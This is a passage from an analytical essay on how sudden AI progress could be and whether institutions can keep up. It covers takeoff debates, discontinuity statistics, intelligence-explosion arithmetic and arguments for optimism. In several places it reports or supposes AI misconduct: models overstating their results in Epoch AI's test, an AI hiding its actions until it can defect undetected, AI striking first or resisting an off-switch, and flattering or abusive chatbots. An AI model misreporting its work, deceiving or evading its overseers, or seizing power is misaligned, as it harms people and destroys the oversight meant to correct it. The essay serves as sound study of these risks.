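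These obstacles look overwhelming if a rival is certain that it will be trampled, but governments are rarely so certain. The rival might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it against the rival. If the rival thought each of these was 50 percent likely, given the ones before it, it would see a 12.5 percent chance of being trampled. Promises and safeguards that lowered the chance of the United States using its advantage to 20 percent would reduce the chance of being trampled to 5 percent. That might be low enough to make a nuclear war look like the worse risk. Imperfect promises could therefore be worth making, though they would help least when a jump was clearly about to happen.

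### When the growing power is an AI

The rising power might also be an AI system. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems that have different goals, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. Goldstein excludes vastly stronger AI because it wouldn't bargain with humans, just as people don't bargain with ants. A sudden jump could therefore take AI past the range where bargaining is possible before anyone had made an offer.

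Within that range, Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to have unusual trouble agreeing on who would win. Countries can often judge a rival by its earlier wars and the number of tanks it has, but nobody has fought a war against AI. A model's score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how it would do in a war. Some people might also dismiss the idea that a machine could be a party to a bargain.

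The commitment problem may be harder still, because AI systems will probably keep improving. More data and computing power make them more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may help to design its own successors. Humans might refuse a fair bargain because a stronger AI could break it later. The AI, expecting humans to attack for this reason, might strike first.

Some obvious compromises would themselves shift power, as giving up the Golan Heights would. If humans let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger and can demand more. If the AI accepts an off-switch, it depends on humans never using the switch unfairly.

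In the earlier example, the declining state's chance of winning a war fell by 0.025 a year for 20 years and stopped at 0.1. The rising state kept the peace while conceding less each year. By the end, a war was worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the declining state, so the rising state no longer had to concede anything. If humans are in the declining state's position, peace may last throughout without securing them a good outcome, because they eventually have no threat left to bargain with. Their share then depends on what the AI values or on other reasons to cooperate, such as trade.

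Humans have one advantage that a declining state usually lacks, because they build the systems whose growth threatens them. Britain could not have stopped Germany's economy from growing before 1914, but a company can decide not to train its next model. Goldstein therefore recommends capping increases in AI capabilities, along with measuring them better and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions. A cap would address the cause of the commitment problem, but each company or country would need to trust the others to keep to it, so humans would first have to solve the commitment problem among themselves.

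## How sudden a jump in machine intelligence could be

The more power a declining state stands to lose within a year, the more reason it has to attack, so peace may depend on how suddenly AI can improve. Researchers use the term "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it. Paul Christiano expects takeoff to build up over years, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expects it to come almost without warning.

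### Four years or one

In a 2018 essay, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

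One test for a fast takeoff is whether world output doubles without having first doubled over a period four times as long. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* found one case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The rest of history, including the Industrial Revolution, doesn't meet the test. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, so the two exceptions are weak evidence that a fast takeoff has ever happened.

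Christiano's main argument is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the thing itself. If many companies are competing, one of them will sell the worse version. AI that could double the economy in a year should therefore come after weaker AI that doubles it in four.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a slightly worse version of a technology may have much smaller effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it contained almost all the same technology but did almost nothing. He also doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic output, because institutions would hold it back. He noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was bureaucratic. He expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI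 Takeoff Speeds* remarks that output would still work as a measure if someone could put a dollar value on whatever AI systems built for themselves afterwards.

A less dramatic problem with the test is that output can leap even if AI improves steadily, as *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI produces 0.1 percent as much as the rest of the economy, and its output quadruples every year while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total output grows by 4 percent in the second year, 7 percent in the third, 19 percent in the fourth and 58 percent in the fifth. In the sixth year it more than doubles. This takeoff fails Christiano's test because output rises by only about two-thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. A finance ministry would get little warning from total output, but it would see AI's output quadruple every year from the start if statisticians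 measured it separately.

### From chimpanzees to nuclear power

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for a leap comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and their brains have much the same parts. Yet humans build nuclear power stations, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. Natural selection favoured people who could chip hand axes and outwit one another, and the same kind of brain could also do metallurgy and nuclear physics, though it was never selected for them. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI developers could find such a change by accident.

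Christiano answers that evolution favours animals that leave more descendants, and was not optimising for what humans turned out to be good at. Inventing things, for example, may have done little to help a chimpanzee reproduce. If a breeder who had chosen dogs for their coats for a century started choosing them for speed, the dogs would quickly get faster. Greyhound breeders could not expect the same improvement, because they have been choosing for speed all along. AI developers are more like the greyhound breeders. They have always wanted useful systems, so they should already have taken most of the easy gains.

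*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises this reply, while conceding that arguments on both sides are speculative. It is unclear whether developers will pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful. A commenter on the same essay thinks this matters less than it seems, and would expect gradual progress even if developers searched as blindly as evolution does, as long as they judged each system by how useful it was.

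Christiano's reply is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the human case, but it doesn't rule out a leap. Developers can choose only among the designs they have found. If one small change brings a huge gain, developers who test for usefulness every day will find it sooner than evolution would, but the gain will be just as large. Evolution has produced only one species with advanced technology, so we can't tell from it how common such changes are.

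### How often technology has leapt

Past inventions provide more examples of sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures each jump, or discontinuity, by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress came. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years' progress in five, so the discontinuity would be 95 years.

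The researchers examined 38 trends, from the length of bridges to the temperature at which materials lose their electrical resistance. Twenty contained a discontinuity of at least ten years, and 15 contained one of at least a century. Sixty-three events produced discontinuities, but many of the trends were so irregular that a sudden rise meant little. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. The researchers chose trends that they expected to contain discontinuities, so discontinuities are probably less common in technology generally.

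A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 percent. If only a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share would be 8 percent. At either rate, large discontinuities seem uncommon, but not rare enough to dismiss the possibility of one in AI.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten clear cases, some of which had little to do with a breakthrough. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. It never filled its holds, and it lost money for years.

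Other cases came from steady progress that had to pass a threshold before it counted. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then gained speed and range. The first to cross the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919, was about four times faster than the fastest liner, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped. Anyone who had followed both trends could have predicted this.

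Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-labeling contest, which AlexNet, the program that drew wide attention to neural networks, won in 2012. Two trends that each measure a single skill can't settle whether a more general system would appear suddenly.

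The size of a discontinuity is also a poor guide to how much an invention changed society. The *Great Eastern* was centuries ahead of its trend by Grace's usual measure, but no parliament had to respond to it. The printing press isn't among the ten cases because the record of book production is too irregular. Yet it came with a lasting change of pace, as the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43, and governments and churches spent centuries working out how to respond to cheap books.

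### When AI speeds up its own improvement

People made all of those improvements. If AI systems do the work of improving AI, each gain can speed up the next. Economists often describe this with a short equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI's ability on some scale, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next few go like this:

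| r | First four doublings, in years | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | Growth continues, but ever more slowly in percentage terms |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Exponential growth |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Infinite ability after 2 years |

When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Nobody expects ability to become infinite, because something must run out first, and the equation will then stop describing what happens. Grace found a curve of this kind in the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships, which seemed to be heading for infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* had set its size record about a decade earlier, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

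Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI could speed up its own progress through better software alone, with a fixed number of chips. Its example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If that pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Progress speeds up when the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each doubling, and slows down when it grows more slowly.

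To judge whether progress would accelerate or slow down, Forethought estimates how many times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, the same threshold as for the exponent r, which is a different quantity. For image recognition, the estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Allowing for kinds of progress that this figure leaves out, Forethought puts the number for AI software at about 1 to 4.

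That evidence comes from years when researchers' computing power kept growing. With a fixed number of chips, they could run fewer experiments. They might also have found easy ideas at each new scale of computing in those years, and fixed chips would leave no new scale to explore. On the other hand, better software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Weighing these points, Forethought lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. At 2, it would take about 30 percent less time. This range does not yet show whether software alone would sustain an explosion.

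Institutions could experience even the slower outcomes as a jump. If the number were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each doubling would take longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in just under a year.

### The time each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI developers work in rounds. A system helps to build a successor, which the developer must train and test before it can help to build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the length of a round, called the generation time, determines whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time.

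The paper borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and so on. The total is

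2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would be complete by the end of year 4. Even if each round added just one point of ability instead of doubling it, the total would still pass every limit by then, because there would be infinitely many rounds.

If every round takes a full year but each system squares the ability of the last, ability that starts at 2 goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 by the end of year 4. Growth accelerates every year, but ability is still finite after any number of years, because only one round happens each year. Larger improvements per round would not change this as long as the time per round stays fixed.

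A shrinking generation time isn't always enough either. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit even though the individual rounds shrink toward zero. Ten years would allow only about 12,000 rounds. The exact condition is that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and that ability rises past every limit as the number of rounds grows.

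It seems very unlikely that developers could cut the time between AI generations to near zero. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but these improvements soon run out if the model stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. Forethought suggests that developers could use some of their gains to train faster. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. They would have to repeat such gains many times to get near zero.

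A minimum generation time rules out infinite speed but still allows very fast growth. If no doubling in Solomonoff's series can take less than a month, computers at the end of year 4 are 64 times faster than at the start, rather than infinitely faster. Over the next year their speed doubles 12 more times, a further 4,096-fold increase. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a similar path plausible, in which growth starts at a steady human pace, accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles at a much faster steady pace and finally levels off as it approaches some limit.

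Early measurements may not show which path AI is on. If ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and this pattern continued indefinitely, ability would still be finite in every month, though many people would think it was heading for infinity. Measuring how long each round of improvement takes, and whether that time can fall much further, would be more informative.

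### Test scores that shot up in 2026

Some AI test scores have risen so quickly that they look like sudden jumps. When ARC Prize launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every part of it and leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The gap between those two scores shows how much can depend on the software around a model, and developers can change that software much faster than they can train a new model.

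The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on tasks closer to ordinary work. It gives them real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

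This is a pass-or-fail score, and such scores can leap while the underlying ability improves smoothly. Suppose every project has 20 parts and the client accepts it only if all of them are right. If an agent gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, then

share of projects accepted = p²⁰

A score of 2.5 percent corresponds to getting about 83 percent of the parts right, and a score of 41.3 percent to about 96 percent. The agent finishes more than 16 times as many projects, but its error rate per part has fallen by only about three-quarters. Real projects don't divide this neatly, so the calculation shows how a leap could arise but doesn't measure how smooth the progress was. The leap also depends on which model one picks, since Anthropic's comparison gives about 21 percent for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

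A leap in machine intelligence can be real even if the underlying progress is smooth. A client can't use a logo with the company's name misspelt, however good the rest of it is. For freelancers, the number of finished projects matters more than the error rate, just as passengers in 1919 cared whether an aeroplane could cross the ocean.

Yudkowsky has described a more worrying threshold, at which a smooth rise in an AI's ability to hide what it is doing would look like a sudden change to people who watched only its behaviour. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have good reason to behave well, because its operators would otherwise catch it. A slightly better one that was sure it could hide everything might stop behaving well at once. This gives us less reason to hope that clumsy deceivers will provide a warning. Some might still misjudge their chances and get caught,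 but the careful ones would look exactly like honest systems.

### Can AI invent better ways to train AI?

A model that scores high on freelance projects may not be able to improve its successors. Epoch AI tested that ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised and the models had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

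Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the method. The test covers only one invention, so it can't show how often models would succeed at others. The result still counts against the view that an explosion has started, because an explosion needs new training methods, among other improvements. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had reported a similar weakness. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

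Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In an earlier post, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it may be too high.

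Amdahl's law helps reconcile these figures with Epoch AI's test. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest went no faster, the whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. But as long as models are weak at finding new ideas, people will have to supply them, which limits how far the generation time can fall.

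The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is more striking than the present speed-up. By the same calculation, going from 26 to 90 percent would raise the speed-up from 1.35 times to 10 times. Most of the acceleration would come near the end, when people did only a small part of the work. Inventing new methods may well be among the last tasks left to people, in which case we could infer little from rapid gains on other tasks about when machines will do it.

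### How much changes between decisions

An institution that has to respond to AI needs to know how much AI will change during one decision cycle, the time it takes to notice a problem and put a response into force. If each generation of AI is g times as capable as the last, then

change per decision cycle = g^(D/T)

where D is the length of the decision cycle and T is the generation time. Suppose an agency needs two years to make a rule, and each generation is 1.5 times as capable as the one before. If a generation takes six months, AI becomes about five times as capable while the agency works. If it takes one month, AI becomes nearly 17,000 times as capable. These multiples depend on how one measures capability, but the number of generations doesn't. The agency's rule is either four generations out of date or 24.

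The agency could face a jump even if Christiano is right that progress will be gradual, as with the court that took twenty months to rule on an AI adviser.

Smooth progress helps an institution that checks often enough to notice it. Suppose an agent does projects with 20 parts, starts with an error rate of 20 percent on each part, and halves that rate every six months. An agency that tests it every six months will see it complete 1 percent of projects, then 12, 36, 60 and 78 percent, while an agency that tests it every two years will see it go straight from 1 percent to 78 percent.

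## Why arguments for optimism usually assume that no jump occurs

Frequent tests help only if people have time to fix the problems they find, and many people who expect AI to turn out well assume there will be time. In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five relatively optimistic researchers: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. According to *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020), all five seemed to expect AI to develop without a discontinuity, and three mentioned that people would probably fix problems as they came up. Bergal, who conducted many of the interviews, noted that much of the reasoning was not especially technical. An economist or sociologist might be better placed than a safety researcher to judge whether companies will repair a faulty system or just patch it and carry on.

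### What Shah's 90 percent depends on

Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, guessed that there was a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not drive humanity extinct by working against it, even without extra effort by people concerned about the long-term future. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* calls the figure extremely rough. Shah later summarised the reasons in a newsletter:

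- Developers will see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants a dangerous system.
- Future systems may be bundles of rules of thumb, as present ones seem to be, rather than single-minded pursuers of a goal.
- Systems up to about ten times as intelligent as people will probably use concepts that people can understand, which makes them easier to supervise.
- Racing gains a developer only a little influence and adds to a danger that the developer shares.

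A discontinuous takeoff would weaken every argument except the one about rules of thumb. Shah calls the other three "quite weak" in that case. In the interview he put the chance of doom after a discontinuous takeoff at 70 percent, though he was much less confident in that number than in his others.

These figures limit how likely he can have thought a discontinuity was. If q is its probability and s is the risk in a gradual takeoff, then

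total risk = 0.7q + s(1 − q)

For the total risk to be 10 percent, the probability of a discontinuity (q) can be at most about 14 percent, even if the risk without one (s) is zero. If s is 5 percent, q is about 8 percent. Someone who accepts a 70 percent risk with a discontinuity and a 5 percent risk without one, but thinks a discontinuity is as likely as not, gets a total risk of 37.5 percent. That person agrees with Shah about the risk in each case and disagrees only about how likely a discontinuity is.

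In April 2025 Shah, one of the five, was the first author of a long Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety, which lists "approximate continuity" among its assumptions. This means that AI will not improve in large jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into it. The assumption still allows for large jumps over short periods of time, because AI might speed up AI research.

Christiano estimated in 2023 that there was a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, and a 46 percent chance that people would irreversibly spoil their future within ten years of building powerful AI. In 2019 he had estimated that the danger from AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent. These figures measure different things, so they don't prove that he became more pessimistic, but his estimates show that someone can expect a gradual takeoff and still expect a lot of trouble. Hanson told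 AI Impacts that progress would probably take centuries, because the AI boom at the time resembled earlier ones that had come to little. The events of 2026 make that forecast look badly wrong.

### Fixing problems as they appear

Shah's main reason for optimism works best if a dangerous tendency appears while systems are still too weak to do great harm. Suppose a tendency becomes visible at one level on some scale of ability and catastrophic at three times that level. If each new system is 1.5 times as capable as the last, at least two systems will show the tendency while it is still fairly harmless. If each is ten times as capable as the last, about half of all such tendencies will first appear in a system that can already cause a catastrophe.

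Shah gave AI Impacts a more extreme example, in which people use a "2X human AI" for a few months and then somebody suddenly deploys a "10,000X" one. Developers who had made the weaker system safe would have good evidence about a slightly stronger one, but very little about the 10,000X system. A system that hid its aims until it could act on them would give no early sign, whether the increase in capability was small or large. Christiano said he would worry more if he saw an AI attempt such a betrayal without causing serious harm.

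Developers may also notice a problem without being able to solve it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began to withdraw it within days. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* recounts that Grok's developer took it down briefly and then released it again. Both companies reacted quickly, which supports Shah. But OpenAI could restore an earlier version, and in both cases a new release could stop the harm. A new release would not help if the faulty system had already copied itself elsewhere or given someone the design of a weapon.

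Shah expects researchers to find the underlying cause of a fault, and admits that he doesn't know why others expect superficial repairs. A commenter on his newsletter says machine learning has a strong culture of trying random fixes until something seems to work. Gleave similarly complained that the field, unlike aircraft engineering, put too much emphasis on impressive results and too little on reliability. Shah told AI Impacts that historical studies of how people dealt with new technologies could change his mind.

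A jump would also undermine Shah's point about racing. He argued that a sensible company won't hurry if doing so gives it slightly more influence but slightly raises everyone's risk of extinction. But he said he would worry more if a little extra speed made a decisive strategic advantage much more likely. The first company to make a large jump might gain such an advantage.

### Learning from small disasters

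In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous liquid, and no law required a safety test. President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law that did in June 1938. Many people hope that AI will follow this pattern. Shah expects AI failures that fall short of extinction to come before any that would cause it, and both governments and engineers could act on those early failures.

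This argument works only if enough time passes between the point when AI can cause a disaster that kills a hundred people and the point when it can cause one from which nobody recovers. Suppose that smaller disasters happen at random, once every two years on average, and that passing a law in response takes eight months. The chance that a disaster leads to a law in time is 99 percent if the two points are ten years apart, 49 percent if they are two years apart, and zero if they are six months apart. If smaller disasters were ten times as frequent, the chance of one happening within those six months would be 92 percent, but the law would still come too late.

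Eight months is also quick. Members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 began to spread, although the disease had killed millions. Governments can also learn the wrong lesson. One that had just seen criminals use AI to shut down a hospital might rush to build better AI for its own police and army.

Hanson worries that if warnings of doom come too early, the public may stop listening when the doom doesn't arrive. He told AI Impacts that AI safety has thousands of "fans" who predict doom more confidently than the researchers do.

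### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed case for expecting institutions to keep up. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They divide progress into the invention of new methods, product development, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work, law and customs around the products. They expect the large effects on the economy and society to take decades because the last stage is the slowest.

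These arguments are modeled on the adoption of electric motors. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one, changed nothing else, and gained little. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says it took 40 years to work out that electricity could bring power to any spot in a factory, which let owners arrange the machines along an assembly line. They also had to change how they hired and trained people.

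The same delay occurs in software on a smaller scale. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is finding out what customers want, and testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. If AI cut the coding time to zero and changed nothing else, the whole job would be done only 1.5 times as fast. He also reports that AI agents became far more accurate over about two years, but that their reliability, which includes whether they give the same result twice, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

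Narayanan himself says that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through AI that improves itself. He and Kapoor are less consistent about how much self-improvement would matter. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that the main limits on AI lie outside it, in things like clinical trials and regulation, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

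The best-known opponents of the normal-technology view, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, don't predict a discontinuity either. They compare their forecast to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous everywhere, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it." The two groups' joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, November 2025), defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply. Both groups expect AI to be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agree that if strong AGI is in use within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about the speed of progress rather than its smoothness.

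The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most careful users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Suppose 1,000 organisations each wait ten years on average to adopt a dangerous tool, and each has the same chance of adopting it on any day until it does. Half will have adopted it after about seven years, but the first will adopt it within four days on average. Slow adoption may therefore delay mass unemployment for years, but it hardly delays a harm that one reckless organisation can cause.

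The most important users in the *AI 2027* scenario are AI companies, governments and armies. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day the model is ready, without having to persuade outside organisations such as hospitals to adopt it. Strong AGI might also do much of the reorganising that took factory owners 40 years when they switched to electric motors, because AGI, unlike a motor, could learn how a factory works and suggest a better layout.

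Each side can cite numbers that support its view. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. These numbers are compatible, because people can try a tool long before they change how they work.

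Some of the two groups' predictions already look dated. The joint statement predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to finding the surprising connections between fields that lead to great discoveries. AI systems resolved dozens of famous mathematical problems later that year, so he was probably wrong about their creativity. These results are much weaker evidence about adoption, because the proofs didn't require businesses to reorganise.

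Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reduces the normal-technology view to a prediction that no fast path leads to very general and very capable AI, and a choice to keep people in control even when removing them would be tempting. A jump would make the prediction false and the choice much harder. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI's effects may arrive gradually only "at first".

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They say that institutions need serious reform and ask, for example, whether drug trials could be faster. That is sensible if faster trials bring cures sooner. But slow procedures are also part of the reason to expect a slow transition, so reformers would have to remove the delays that only waste time and keep those that give people a chance to object.

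### Trade and property rights

Powerful countries usually trade with weak ones instead of conquering them. According to *AGI & War*, the economist Garett Jones has suggested that this is evidence against the idea that a superintelligence would destroy us. Hanson has long argued, along similar lines, that people should care more about whether future machines obey the law than about whether they share our values. If the machines honoured contracts, people could live well on their investments, much as pensioners do now among younger and stronger neighbours.

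Both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. An AI that needs one second to do an hour of a person's work may still hire the person if it has something more valuable to do with that second. But it won't pay more for the hour of work than the second is worth. If a second of computing costs a cent, the person earns at most a cent an hour.

*AGI & War* bases its reply on this fall in wages. Today, people's work produces most of an economy's output. The United States could probably occupy Mexico, but it would destroy much of the value Mexicans produce and lose an important trading partner, and what remained would not be worth the trouble. Once AI can do the work, land and minerals become the valuable part of an economy, and an invader can take those.

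Suppose a country produces goods worth 100 a year, 60 from labour and 40 from land and equipment. An invader who drove out the workers would leave much of the equipment idle. If AI could replace the workers at a cost of 5 a year, the invader would keep 95 a year, and would attack if that was worth more than the cost of the war.

This reply doesn't depend on a jump. If wages fell over 50 years instead of one, the temptation at the end would be the same. But gradual change would give people time to prepare, for instance by spreading ownership of companies. Gallup found in 2025 that 62 percent of American adults owned stocks, so more than a third would have had no income from stocks if their wages had suddenly disappeared. An enemy's nuclear weapons could also deter conquest, however valuable the land.

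The legal version of the argument is easier to defend, because powerful AI systems, or their owners, would need property rules to keep the peace among themselves. If they robbed humans, the weakest of them might fear being robbed next. This defence works only if several parties are about equally strong, which is less likely if one of them jumps ahead. Even then, the strong parties can agree not to protect a weaker group's property. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over the Cherokee Nation's land. Six years later the army drove the Cherokee out, while courts went on protecting the property of the settlers who replaced them.

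Hanson also told AI Impacts that economists have studied the losses people face when they hire an agent who knows more than they do, and that these losses are usually limited even if the agent is smarter. Shah called the claim that such losses are always limited "crazy", and said that he and others had searched for papers on it and found few. A client who loses a lot to a dishonest lawyer can usually dismiss the lawyer and sue, but after a jump people might not be able to do either.

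### The decline of violence and the spread of democracy

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the most popular historical reason for optimism. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he shows that homicide rates in Western Europe have fallen ten- to fiftyfold since the late Middle Ages, and argues that war and cruelty have declined too. His explanations include strong states, trade, and what he calls an escalator of reason, by which people learn to take other points of view. Many of his readers assume that the decline will continue, though he doesn't claim that it must.

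The part about war is the least certain. In 2018 the statistician Aaron Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be statistically distinguished from chance. The spread of democracy has also stalled. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that there were more autocracies than democracies.

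Even a genuine trend measured in years may be a poor guide when far more happens in each year. The last war between great powers, in Korea, ended 73 years ago. A simple rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that such a peace continues:

chance of n more years of peace = (73 + 1) / (73 + n + 1)

This gives a 12 percent chance of war in the next ten years. If AI brings a century's worth of new weapons and crises in those ten years, and the risk depends on how much happens rather than how much time passes, then n is 100 and the chance is 57 percent. The rule ignores everything we know about the countries involved, so the comparison matters more than either number.

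A jump could also remove the causes of the decline in violence. Trade makes peace attractive as long as other people's work is worth having. States became less cruel partly because rulers needed taxpayers and soldiers. But Pinker's "escalator of reason" might continue, or even speed up, if greater intelligence improves people's values.

### Optimism that doesn't depend on speed

Christiano's opening argument to AI Impacts doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. If 50 separate dangers each reduced the expected value of the future by 10 percent, only about half a percent of that value would be left, so he starts by doubting that any particular danger is that large. A commenter on Shah's newsletter answers with the analogy of someone falling from a 90-storey building. Most of that person's remaining hope lies in cases where there is a net below, but there probably isn't one. Christiano's argument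 may help people decide which futures are most worth working for, but it doesn't show that those futures are likely.

Another hope is that a much more intelligent mind would also be a better one. Many past injustices rested on mistakes. Defenders of slavery, for example, believed false things about enslaved people, and a mind that recognized such mistakes would have fewer excuses for injustice. If moral questions have correct answers, a superintelligence should be better than we are at finding them. In that case a jump would be good, because the better judgement would arrive sooner.

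The standard objection to the idea that a more intelligent AI would behave more ethically is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An anthropologist can understand a religion better than most of its followers do without believing in it, and an AI might know exactly what people consider right without wanting to do it. Correcting a factual mistake changes the behaviour of someone who already wants to be fair, but developers would first have to give the AI that desire.

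Greater intelligence might also make bargains easier. Unlike governments, two AI systems might be able to check that each will keep its promises by inspecting each other's programs. This would address the commitment problem directly, but each system would have to be sure that the other was not hiding a second program, which may be hard. People would still be unable to check either system, so the two might reach a bargain that benefits them and harms people.

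The most ambitious hope is that a superintelligence that shared human goals would repair institutions itself. It could draft treaties, clear court backlogs and find terms that human diplomats would miss. A sudden jump might then be safer than a slow rise, because ordinary leaders would spend less time in control of dangerous technology.

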